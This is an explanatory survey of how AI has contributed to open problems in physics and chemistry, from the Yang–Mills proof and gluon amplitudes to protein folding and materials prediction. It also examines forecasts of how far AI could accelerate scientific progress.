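The harder problem is ensuring that people understand the mathematics. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, fears that the literature could grow enormously within a decade or two while no human community truly understands it. Sernau's shortened proof suggests that AI can at least make its own arguments more manageable, though 76,000 lines of Lean are still far from a readable explanation. People also need years of training to follow research at this level, and Henry Bradford worries that bright students may no longer have enough reason to begin.

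## What has AI done for open problems in physics?

AI has helped physics most on open problems that are really mathematical. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind most of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Another helped a physicist define the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, in a form physicists had sought for decades. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also concerns equations from physics and needed no experiment. AI has also designed detectors and simulated groups of particles too large to calculate directly. It can do less about questions such as what dark matter is, because the answer depends partly on measurements.

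### Yang–Mills theory exists

In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Electromagnetism is the simplest version. In the versions for the two nuclear forces, the particles that carry the force also act on one another, which makes the equations much harder to solve. Physicists get good predictions from approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that an exact version of the theory exists. One common approximation replaces space and time with a grid of points. Getting from the grid to an exact theory requires showing that the predictions approach fixed values as the spacing shrinks to zero, and that the result obeys the standard axioms for a quantum theory.

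On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that such a theory exists. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the checking. For this proof it approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he recruited four other physicists.

A computer had checked the proof in Lean, so Douglas, Gross and colleagues concentrated on what the theorem meant. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (3 November 2026), they explained that they were comparing the theorem's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A theory of particles that never interact, for example, can also satisfy the usual axioms, so proving only that the axioms hold wouldn't be enough.

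In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work it had built on.

The five physicists kept the proof private while they checked it, which annoyed many mathematicians. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). On 25 November, the group released everything it had, marking the parts it had not assessed. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from KITP, where Gross works, describes a much wider result that also covers the theory of quarks and ways to complete the Standard Model. The group has so far confirmed only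 the part about pure Yang–Mills theory, which has force-carrying particles but no quarks.

Proving that Yang-Mills theory exists is only the first half of a Millennium Prize Problem. The second half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, even though the force-carrying particles in the equations have none. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes for Quantum Field Theory, Partially Solving Yang-Mills Millennium Problem* (2026) credits two breakthroughs with reviving a dormant area of mathematical physics.

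Physicists won't have to change any of their predictions. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that they managed without the proof because their approximations were well tested, and that they would need it only in an unusually controversial case. The blogger, a physicist, had expected AI to have trouble with this problem because specialists disagreed about what would count as a solution, so somebody would have to persuade them as well as prove a theorem. The group's stronger tests are a good start on persuading them.

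### Left-handed particles on a grid

Grids work well for the strong nuclear force but badly for the whole Standard Model, because the weak nuclear force acts only on left-handed particles. A fast particle is left-handed or right-handed depending on how it spins relative to its direction of motion. When physicists put a left-handed particle on a grid, an unwanted right-handed partner tends to appear.

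The simplest example has one dimension of space, where moving right or left plays the part of handedness. On a grid with spacing *a*, a massless particle with momentum *p* has energy

E = sin(pa) ÷ a

For small *p*, this is almost exactly E = p, which describes a particle moving to the right. But the sine curve crosses zero again at p = π/a, where its slope is negative, so the same formula also describes a particle moving to the left. Making the grid finer doesn't remove the second crossing. A theorem from the early 1980s shows that, under mild assumptions, every grid has this problem.

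Around 2000, Martin Lüscher found a way round it for the simplest kind of force, which includes electromagnetism. But *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (November 2026) notes that physicists still had no grid simulation of any theory of this type that kept its symmetries exact.

*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) extends Lüscher's approach to the more complicated forces, including all those in the Standard Model. The method starts from a known way of putting particles of one handedness on a grid, which leaves a phase (a kind of angle) undetermined for each arrangement of the force fields. The phases must fit together so that no prediction depends on arbitrary labels in the equations, and Craig constructed a set of phases that meets this requirement.

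Nathaniel Craig leads a particle theory group in Santa Barbara and is a visiting scientist at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, GPT-6 Astra helped him turn the idea into a detailed proof. Edward Witten, one of the most influential theoretical physicists, accepted the result within weeks. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), he wrote that Craig had overcome the difficulties "with the aid of several new ideas".

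Craig's definition applies to a grid with a fixed spacing. It doesn't cover what happens as the spacing shrinks to zero, which is the question OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof addresses. Another proposal, *Lattice Hamiltonians for Chiral Gauge Theories* (2026), constructs such theories on the edge of a space with an extra dimension, and cites other candidates that don't need one. A definition should eventually let physicists calculate what the full Standard Model predicts when forces are too strong for the usual approximations, but it can't show whether particles exist that the Standard Model leaves out.

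### A formula for something that was supposed to be zero

Earlier in 2026, AI had found a formula in a narrower part of the same field. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and each has a "plus" or "minus" helicity, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a number called an amplitude. Textbook reasoning held that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has minus helicity and the rest have plus, unless there are only three gluons.

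The reasoning is mostly counting. Each of the *n* gluons has a polarisation, an arrow that describes how it vibrates, and each term in the calculation multiplies polarisations and momenta together in pairs. Physicists can describe the gluons so that any two polarisations multiply to zero. A term can then be nonzero only if it pairs every polarisation with a momentum, but each term has at most *n* − 2 momenta. With five gluons, for example, a term has five polarisations and at most three momenta, so every term is zero.

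Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found the loophole. The convenient description involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the gluons line up in a way the researchers call "half-collinear". The argument then fails, and the amplitude need not be zero. Real gluons can't line up like this, because it requires momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. Theorists often use both to simplify calculations.

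For four gluons, the essential part of the amplitude is

A₄ = ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄)

where each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two numbered gluons. The result is always 1, 0 or −1. The formula for six gluons already has 32 terms. But in one special region, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured a formula for any number of gluons, a single product of *n* − 2 simple factors, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it.

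The physicists checked the formula by hand against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also tested it against known laws. One of these is that when a gluon's energy shrinks to zero, the amplitude must reduce to the one without that gluon, times a fixed factor. The four-gluon formula shows how such a test works. As the fourth gluon fades, conservation of momentum forces s₂₃ to equal s₁₂, so

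A₄ → s₁₂ × ½(s₄₁ + s₃₄)

The three-gluon answer is s₁₂, and the rest is the required factor.

Physicists could already calculate any one of these amplitudes with enough patience, so the AI's contribution was to spot the pattern. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, repeats the standard argument that these amplitudes vanish but adds the half-collinear exception.

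AI has also helped physicists finish problems of their own. Giorgio Parisi, another Nobel laureate, and Francesco Zamponi had noticed a puzzling mathematical relationship in the physics of jamming, which is how loose grains lock into a solid. They explained it a decade later with help from Claude, as Skuse reported in July in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math* (2026). Sometimes the help is much more modest. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), which studies a relative of Yang–Mills theory in two dimensions, used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove seven technical steps, but its main ideas were in place before the latest models existed.

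### Fifty designs for a gravitational-wave detector

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that come from events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO sends laser light along two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other, which slightly changes how the light recombines. People designed every part of this layout, but just ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts.

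*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; journal publication 2025) describes a computer search for better gravitational wave detectors, done without a language model. A computer can't easily search layouts by small improvements, because a mirror is either there or not. The team therefore started with a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters and let the computer adjust each one. A mirror that lets all the light through has the same effect as no mirror, so gradual adjustments can change the layout. The smallest grid has up to 187 adjustable settings.

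The program improved thousands of random starting designs in parallel, kept the best and removed any parts of them that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or 170 years on a single processor, and found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. To make the comparison fair, the team first optimised Voyager for each kind of signal.

| Target | Frequency range | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
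|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star collisions | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

For neutron-star collisions, the *average* gain across the range was 4.1. A detector that is 4.1 times as sensitive can see about 4.1 times as far, and the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of the distance:

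4.1³ ≈ 69

It could therefore observe about 69 times as many collisions. All these gains come from simulations. The main comparison covers noise from the laser and quantum effects, and Krenn and colleagues analysed noise from heat separately.

They also worked out why several of the designs succeed. Most of those they examined send laser light in from the far ends of the arms instead of splitting a single beam at the corner. One such design needs two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. Once physicists understand an idea like this, they can reuse it in other detectors.

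### Simulating many particles at once

Physicists know the equations for electrons in a solid, but an exact solution quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. An electron's spin can point up or down, so the quantum state of two spins takes four numbers, one for each combination, and *n* spins take 2ⁿ. For 50 spins that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

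In 2017, Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer replaced this list with a neural network that takes a combination of spins and returns the number for that combination. The computer has to store only the network's weights, perhaps 100,000 of them. To find the state with the lowest energy, it samples some combinations, estimates the energy from them and adjusts the weights to lower the energy. No state can have less energy than the true minimum, so a lower result is better, apart from sampling errors.

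Two very different states, such as one that conducts electricity without resistance and one that doesn't, can have almost the same energy. A network that gets the energy right to within 0.1% could therefore still find the wrong state. Chemists use related networks to calculate how electrons behave in molecules.

### Quantum gravity, dark matter and superconductivity

Large open problems in physics usually mix calculation with measurement, in very different proportions.

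**High-temperature superconductivity** is probably the problem where calculation can achieve most. In 1986, physicists discovered copper-based ceramics that lose all electrical resistance at temperatures higher than the existing theory could explain, and they have argued about the cause ever since. Many of them study the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid and sharing a point takes extra energy. Each point can be empty, hold one electron with spin up or spin down, or hold both, so a grid of 10 by 10 points has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible arrangements. Neural networks may help with this kind of problem. But even a perfect solution wouldn't show that the model includes everything important about the real ceramics, so physicists have to compare it with measurements. They can make those in an ordinary laboratory, and AI could suggest which sample to test next.

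Progress on **dark matter** depends more on data. There seems to be about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Its gravity affects how galaxies rotate and cluster but reveals little about what it is made of. The proposed constituents range from particles far lighter than an electron to black holes heavier than the Sun, a span of more than 80 powers of ten in mass. AI could quickly calculate what signal each candidate would leave in a detector, but finding out which of them exists takes measurements.

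The missing data are much further out of reach for **quantum gravity**, the theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics. Its effects should become strong at about 10¹⁹ GeV, whereas the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 10⁴ GeV. Physicists still have a great deal to calculate, including whether the candidate theories are consistent. Guevara and colleagues expect their gluon method to carry over directly to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. A proof that a candidate contradicts itself would rule it out without an experiment, but several consistent candidates might remain.

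### Why many theories can fit the same data

Suppose that an experiment gives the values 0, 1 and 2 at the points x = 0, 1 and 2. The obvious law is y = x. But

y = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

also fits perfectly for any value of *c*, because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3, the first law predicts 3 and the second predicts 3 + 6c. No amount of thinking about the three measurements can determine *c*.

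A physicist would choose c = 0 because it is simpler, which is usually sensible but can be wrong. The Standard Model originally had massless neutrinos, the simplest assumption, but neutrinos change type on their way from the Sun, which they can do only if they have mass.

Particle physicists can produce theories faster than they can collect the data to test them. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported a small excess of pairs of photons that hinted at a new particle. Theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it. By the following August, the excess had disappeared as the collider collected more data. It had been a statistical fluke and needed none of those explanations.

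AI makes this kind of work, which physicists jokingly call "ambulance chasing", much faster. OpenAI describes how Inigo Valenzuela Lombera, a doctoral student in Santa Barbara, and his colleagues use its models to build and test explanations for an unexpected collider result. They have to propose new particles or interactions, write the code, run a simulation and check that the idea doesn't conflict with anything else physicists know. Before AI, this could take weeks of a student's time. The last step is the most useful because it eliminates theories. But with a fluke like the one in 2015, faster work would mostly have produced more wrong papers.

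Physicists haven't learned everything they can from the data they already have. In 2007, astronomers searching old recordings from an Australian radio telescope found an intense burst of radio waves, a few thousandths of a second long, from far outside our galaxy. The telescope had recorded it in 2001. Nobody had known that such bursts existed, and astronomers have since found many more. An AI that could search every archive for patterns nobody thought to look for might find other surprises, including traces of dark matter. It would also find many flukes, so physicists would still want new data to confirm its findings.

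AI could also help by choosing experiments well. In the example above, the two laws differ by only 0.375c at x = 1.5, but by 6c, or 16 times as much, at x = 3. Choosing a good experiment can therefore help more than a large improvement in precision. The Canadian observatory that solved the neutrino puzzle is a real example of a well-chosen experiment.

Searching archived data is least likely to help with quantum gravity, because an archive can't contain effects that no instrument was sensitive enough to record. Krenn and colleagues suggest that their method for designing gravitational-wave detectors could also design detectors for dark matter and some aspects of quantum gravity. Physicists would still have to build these detectors, though most of the team's gravitational-wave designs could be upgrades to the existing LIGO sites and wouldn't need new kilometre-long vacuum tubes.

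## What has AI done for open problems in chemistry?

AI has largely solved one of chemistry's best-known problems, predicting the shape of a protein from its sequence. It has also made some calculations about molecules more accurate and proposed hundreds of thousands of new crystals. Making such crystals is much harder than proposing them. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds listed in large databases of predicted materials. Only three were new and had their atoms arranged as predicted.

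### The shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take a laboratory months or years. By 2021, laboratories had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose amino acid sequences were known, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

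AlphaFold 2 starts by comparing a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, many of them from other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network estimates the distance between every pair of amino acids and adjusts the estimates to make them consistent. For example, if amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 4 from C, then A can't be more than 9 from C. The network then places every amino acid in space and repeats the whole process several times to refine the result.

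In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet released. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms for a protein's backbone and 1.5 for all its atoms, compared with 2.8 and 3.5 for the next best method. The backbone error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms, and most of the predictions were nearly as good as laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest, with a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms on about 3,000 newer structures.

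CASP's co-founder John Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" protein structure prediction, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team, as Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, but it does worse on combinations unlike those in its training data. In February 2026, the DeepMind spin-off Isomorphic Labs announced a system that is more than twice as accurate on the least familiar combinations of protein and drug. The system also estimates how strongly a drug will bind, which a structure alone doesn't reveal.

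Other groups have caught up quickly. In May, the research institute Biohub used its open-source model ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that Biohub also designed proteins to attach to targets involved in cancer and immune disease, and that a high proportion worked in the laboratory. The computational biologist Martin Steinegger wonders how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from known ones. This matters because most of the new entries come from poorly understood microbes in soil, oceans and other environments.

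Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese team came first in several categories at this year's CASP, an international protein structure prediction competition, by running several prediction programs and choosing among their answers.

AlphaFold predicts where a protein ends up but not how it gets there. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have

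3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

possible shapes. A protein could never try them all, yet many fold in less than a second. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026) explains that current methods can't predict the route a protein takes, how fast it folds, the full range of shapes it adopts or how easily it misfolds. Problems with folding contribute to Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis, so these gaps matter in medicine too. They may also be harder to close with AlphaFold's approach, because most measured structures are snapshots that reveal little about movement.

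### Calculating what electrons do

AlphaFold can learn from related proteins and from thousands of measured structures. Chemists often have no comparable data for an unfamiliar molecule, so to predict whether it will react, they must calculate the energy of its electrons.

As with electrons in a solid, the number of possible arrangements soon becomes too large for an exact calculation. The states that electrons can occupy in a molecule are called orbitals. In one standard small set, a water molecule has 24 orbitals for five electrons with spin up and five with spin down. The number of arrangements is

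(ways to choose 5 orbitals from 24)² = 42,504² ≈ 1.8 billion

With the same kind of orbitals, the 42 electrons of benzene have about 10⁴⁵ arrangements.

Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density, which is a single number at each point in space, no matter how many electrons there are. In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that this density is enough to determine the lowest energy exactly. But nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the energy that accounts for the subtle ways electrons avoid one another. Chemists use approximate formulas, called functionals, and have written hundreds of them.

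The usual target is "chemical accuracy", an error below 1 kcal/mol. Small errors matter because the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. At room temperature, an error in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of

e^(error ÷ 0.59), with the error in kcal/mol

An error of 1 kcal/mol makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol by a factor of about 160. Many widely used functionals have errors of several kcal/mol.

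Microsoft's Skala, described in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), replaces the handwritten formula with a neural network trained on energies from slower, more accurate methods. Its average error is about 1 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break a small molecule into separate atoms. On a much broader set of tests that includes reaction barriers and weak attractions between molecules, its weighted average error is about 3.9 kcal/mol. The best conventional functionals do about as well on those tests but take more computing power.

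Skala has therefore roughly reached chemical accuracy for one kind of energy, but not for chemistry in general. The tests mainly cover small molecules made of lighter elements. Many catalysts contain metals such as iron, whose electrons are much harder to approximate. The neural networks that physicists use to represent quantum states may help with these metals, but they need far more computing per molecule.

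### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

Predictions of new materials rely on DFT too. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which should be stable.

"Stable" here means that the crystal can't lower its energy by separating into other materials. Suppose elements A and B have zero energy and the compound AB has an energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. A sample with three atoms of A for each atom of B could separate into AB and leftover A, with an average energy of −50 meV per atom. A new compound A₃B is therefore stable only if its energy is below −50 meV per atom.

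The margins are often small compared with the errors. Many predicted compounds are stable by less than 43 meV per atom, which is 1 kcal per mole of atoms. Databases sometimes disagree by much more. The compound Ti₂Pt₈Ge is stable by 45 meV per atom in the Materials Project, a leading public database, but unstable by 103 meV per atom in Alexandria, another database.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri also found little evidence that the crystals on GNoME's list were at once new, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Many contain scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most applications.

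### The A-Lab and its critics

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The A-Lab chooses targets that calculations predict to be stable. Language models trained on published papers propose recipes, robots mix and heat the powders, and software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. If a recipe fails, the system uses the result to propose another.

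Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of the critique, about two-thirds were probably known materials in which elements share positions at random, rather than the ordered versions the calculations had predicted. Chemists had already reported most of the others.

DFT searches of this kind can easily miss disorder, because they compare ordered crystals at absolute zero, and heat favours mixing. In Hf₂MoIr, for example, molybdenum and iridium make up half the atoms. At 1,000 °C, placing them at random lowers the free energy by about 38 meV per atom, so the ordered arrangement survives only if it lowers the energy by more than that. An X-ray pattern can distinguish the two arrangements, but the difference may be a single faint line. When Di Gianluca and colleagues made this compound,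 the line that would have shown the predicted order was missing.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues of the A-Lab team replied to their critics in *Author Correction*, published in *Nature*. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and judged the other four inconclusive.

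The success rate therefore fell only from 71% to 63%, but it now measures how often the robots made the material the software had specified, counting partly disordered versions as successes. The A-Lab still did well by that measure, but the correction largely concedes the critics' point about whether it discovered new materials.

### How many predictions turn out to be right?

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds, each containing three elements. All were suitable for arc melting, a quick method that fuses the ingredients with an electric arc. The team counted an attempt as a success only if the compound was new and its atoms had the predicted order.

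GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si passed. A fourth compound, YCoSi₃, formed a previously unreported structure, but not the predicted one, and chemists had listed its composition in 1974. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structures, and eleven separated into other materials. Two formed as predicted but were already known. The Materials Project had labelled one of these, YSnCu, "theoretical", although a standard database of measured crystals contains it. Forgotten results have caused the same trouble with the Erdős problems.

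Other groups' results, which Di Gianluca and colleagues review, vary enormously:

| Compounds tested | Attempted | New compounds made |
|---|---|---|
| One well-understood family, with 18 valence electrons | 16 | 15 |
| Sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 |
| Targets from databases | 16 | 1, plus 6 already reported |
| Three-element compounds suitable for arc melting | 34 | 3 |

The best result came from a family in which chemists already had good intuitions about what would form. This suggests a large general list of candidates can't yet replace knowledge of a particular kind of chemistry. A simple filter might help, though. One model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's composition alone gave the three successes a chance of 20% or less, and nine of the ten disordered compounds a chance above 50%.

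Three successes in 34 is about 9%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 24%. If the same range applied to GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals, between about 7,000 and 90,000 would be real. This estimate is rough because GNoME's crystals include very different kinds of material. Even 7,000 would be a large addition to chemistry, but identifying them would take much better filters or a great many experiments.

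### Laboratories that run overnight

The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). An AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next experiments. People still set the direction of the research. If a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

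Robots do especially well when they can quickly measure success as a number. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals in search of recipes that gave bright, pure light in six chosen colours. It then made the crystals in batches 30 times as large. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) explains that making materials that need high temperatures or several processing steps remains hard to automate at scale.

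AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed by suggesting better conditions. Sun (2026) describes one case in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*. Haozhe Wang's students at Duke University expected to need months of further trials to grow a semiconductor only a few atoms thick. AI suggested settings based on published papers and the group's own equipment, and the material grew on the first attempt. This is valuable because published recipes often fail on another laboratory's furnace. However, one success can't show how often the method works, and Wang stresses that people remain important throughout the process.

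Language models are much worse at inventing materials that someone can make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models from 2026 searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help cool stacked computer chips. All seven found new materials that passed the calculations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of four per run. But only one material across all seven models had a plausible route to synthesis.

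### Catalysts and superconductors

To predict how well a catalyst will work, researchers usually start by estimating how strongly its surface holds the reacting molecules. The molecules drift away if the surface holds them too weakly and never leave if it holds them too strongly. In 2024, a project led by Meta used AI to calculate this strength faster for about 20,000 materials. The team and its partners also made 572 samples and tested hundreds of electrodes. Their model ranked platinum as a top candidate for producing hydrogen, although they had given it no measurements of platinum. This was a good sign for the method, but chemists have used platinum for this purpose for decades and want an alternative mainly because of its price.

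To be useful, a catalyst that works must also be cheap, last for years and produce little waste. BASF's chemists, for example, had to replace Haber's osmium with iron. Calculations on a clean, perfect surface are little help in predicting how a catalyst will wear out. In October 2026, the American laboratory SLAC (2026) announced that it would lead a government project to discover catalysts with AI and automated experiments, which could supply more of the missing data.

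For superconductors, AI has already helped researchers get from a prediction to a sample. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh K. P. and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, used machine learning to narrow down a family of compounds and then calculated the properties of the best candidates in detail. They made two of the compounds, and both became superconducting at very low temperatures:

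| Compound | Predicted temperature | Measured temperature |
|---|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 3.37 K | 0.81 K |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 1.88 K | 0.95 K |

(K stands for kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K.)

The predictions were too high by factors of about four and two. The original search had also rejected LuRu₃B₂, a real superconductor, because calculations of how its atoms vibrate suggested that it might be unstable. The search could have rejected the best superconductor in the same way.

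Still, theory has rarely done even this well. Scientists have found more than 7,000 superconductors, but only 20 of them through theoretical prediction (Zhang, 2026, *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径*). The predicted ones include some hydrogen-rich compounds, which hold the overall record for superconducting temperature but need enormous pressure.

Neither new compound has much practical use, because both must be cooled to within one degree of absolute zero to superconduct. The record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure is 151 K, or −122 °C, as Posch (2026) reports in *Superconducting Temperature Record Set At Ambient Pressure*. Researchers reached it with a copper-based ceramic that physicists have studied since the 1990s. They squeezed it, cooled it and suddenly released the pressure, which raised its superconducting temperature from 133 K. The calculations behind the two new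 compounds assume that vibrating atoms pair up the electrons. Most physicists doubt that this explains superconductivity in the copper ceramics, so a search based on the same calculations would probably have missed them.

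## How much faster could advanced AI make science?

AI could plausibly make some mathematics and computer science ten or more times as fast. Sciences that depend on experiments will speed up much less unless AI also shortens the experiments. Most scientists who use AI today estimate that it makes their work up to twice as fast, but these estimates are weak evidence that they make discoveries any sooner.

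### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He assumes that millions of copies of the AI would each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them.

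Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, so he thinks talent is scarcer than laboratory time. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. He writes that scientists took 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

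The history of CRISPR supports him only partly. Researchers noticed the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody suggested that they were a defence until 2005, when enough viral DNA was on record to find matches. Experiments confirmed the idea in 2007, and researchers found another essential part of the system in 2011. A cleverer scientist might have saved some, but not all, of those years.

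Amodei lists five limits of his own:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed.
- Some fields lack data, and he doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do much better than today's without a new accelerator.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- Laws and people's habits slow things down.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

For these reasons, he expects biology to advance 10 times as fast, not 100 times. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. Although the second rate is at least as high, the longer period leaves time for slow experiments to finish.

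MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a broader prediction about technology in general and base it mostly on numbers. The computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could run about 10 times as many copies of an equally able AI as a year earlier. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 25 every year, an increase of 2,400%, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The first growth rate is 600 times the second, but this doesn't mean that AI does 600 times as much research as people.

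They think AI will probably match the total research effort of humanity within two decades. Even if AI's effort then grew only fivefold a year, in ten years it would grow by a factor of

5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in a decade. So much is needed because discoveries get harder as a field advances, and because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. They round the figure up to 1,000 and multiply it by 10 to allow for experiments and equipment. The growth they project is still a thousand times larger than that, so they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

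The last factor of 10 is the weak point, because slow experiments may limit progress however much thinking AI does. That factor holds only if enough extra thinking can make up for them.

### How slow steps limit the gain

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose that a project takes one year and that AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p of a year, and the faster part takes p ÷ s, so

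speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up only 60% of a project's work, even a ten-million-fold increase in thinking can't make the project more than 2.5 times as fast. To reach the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects, AI working at 100 times human speed would have to do the work that now takes up about 91% of a biology project's time.

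MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine its rate. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This is a fair defence of their prediction, but many people who hear "a century of progress" will expect new medicines and would be disappointed to get new theorems instead.

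Amdahl's law also covers only a single project whose steps must happen in order. If a laboratory can run ten month-long experiments at once, it gets ten results in a month, although none of them arrives sooner. Amodei relies on this when he argues that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. Running experiments in parallel works only if there are enough laboratories, because a million AI biologists who share today's equipment will spend most of their time waiting for it.

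### Can AI shorten the slow steps?

If AI also makes the slow steps *r* times as fast, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ r + p ÷ s)

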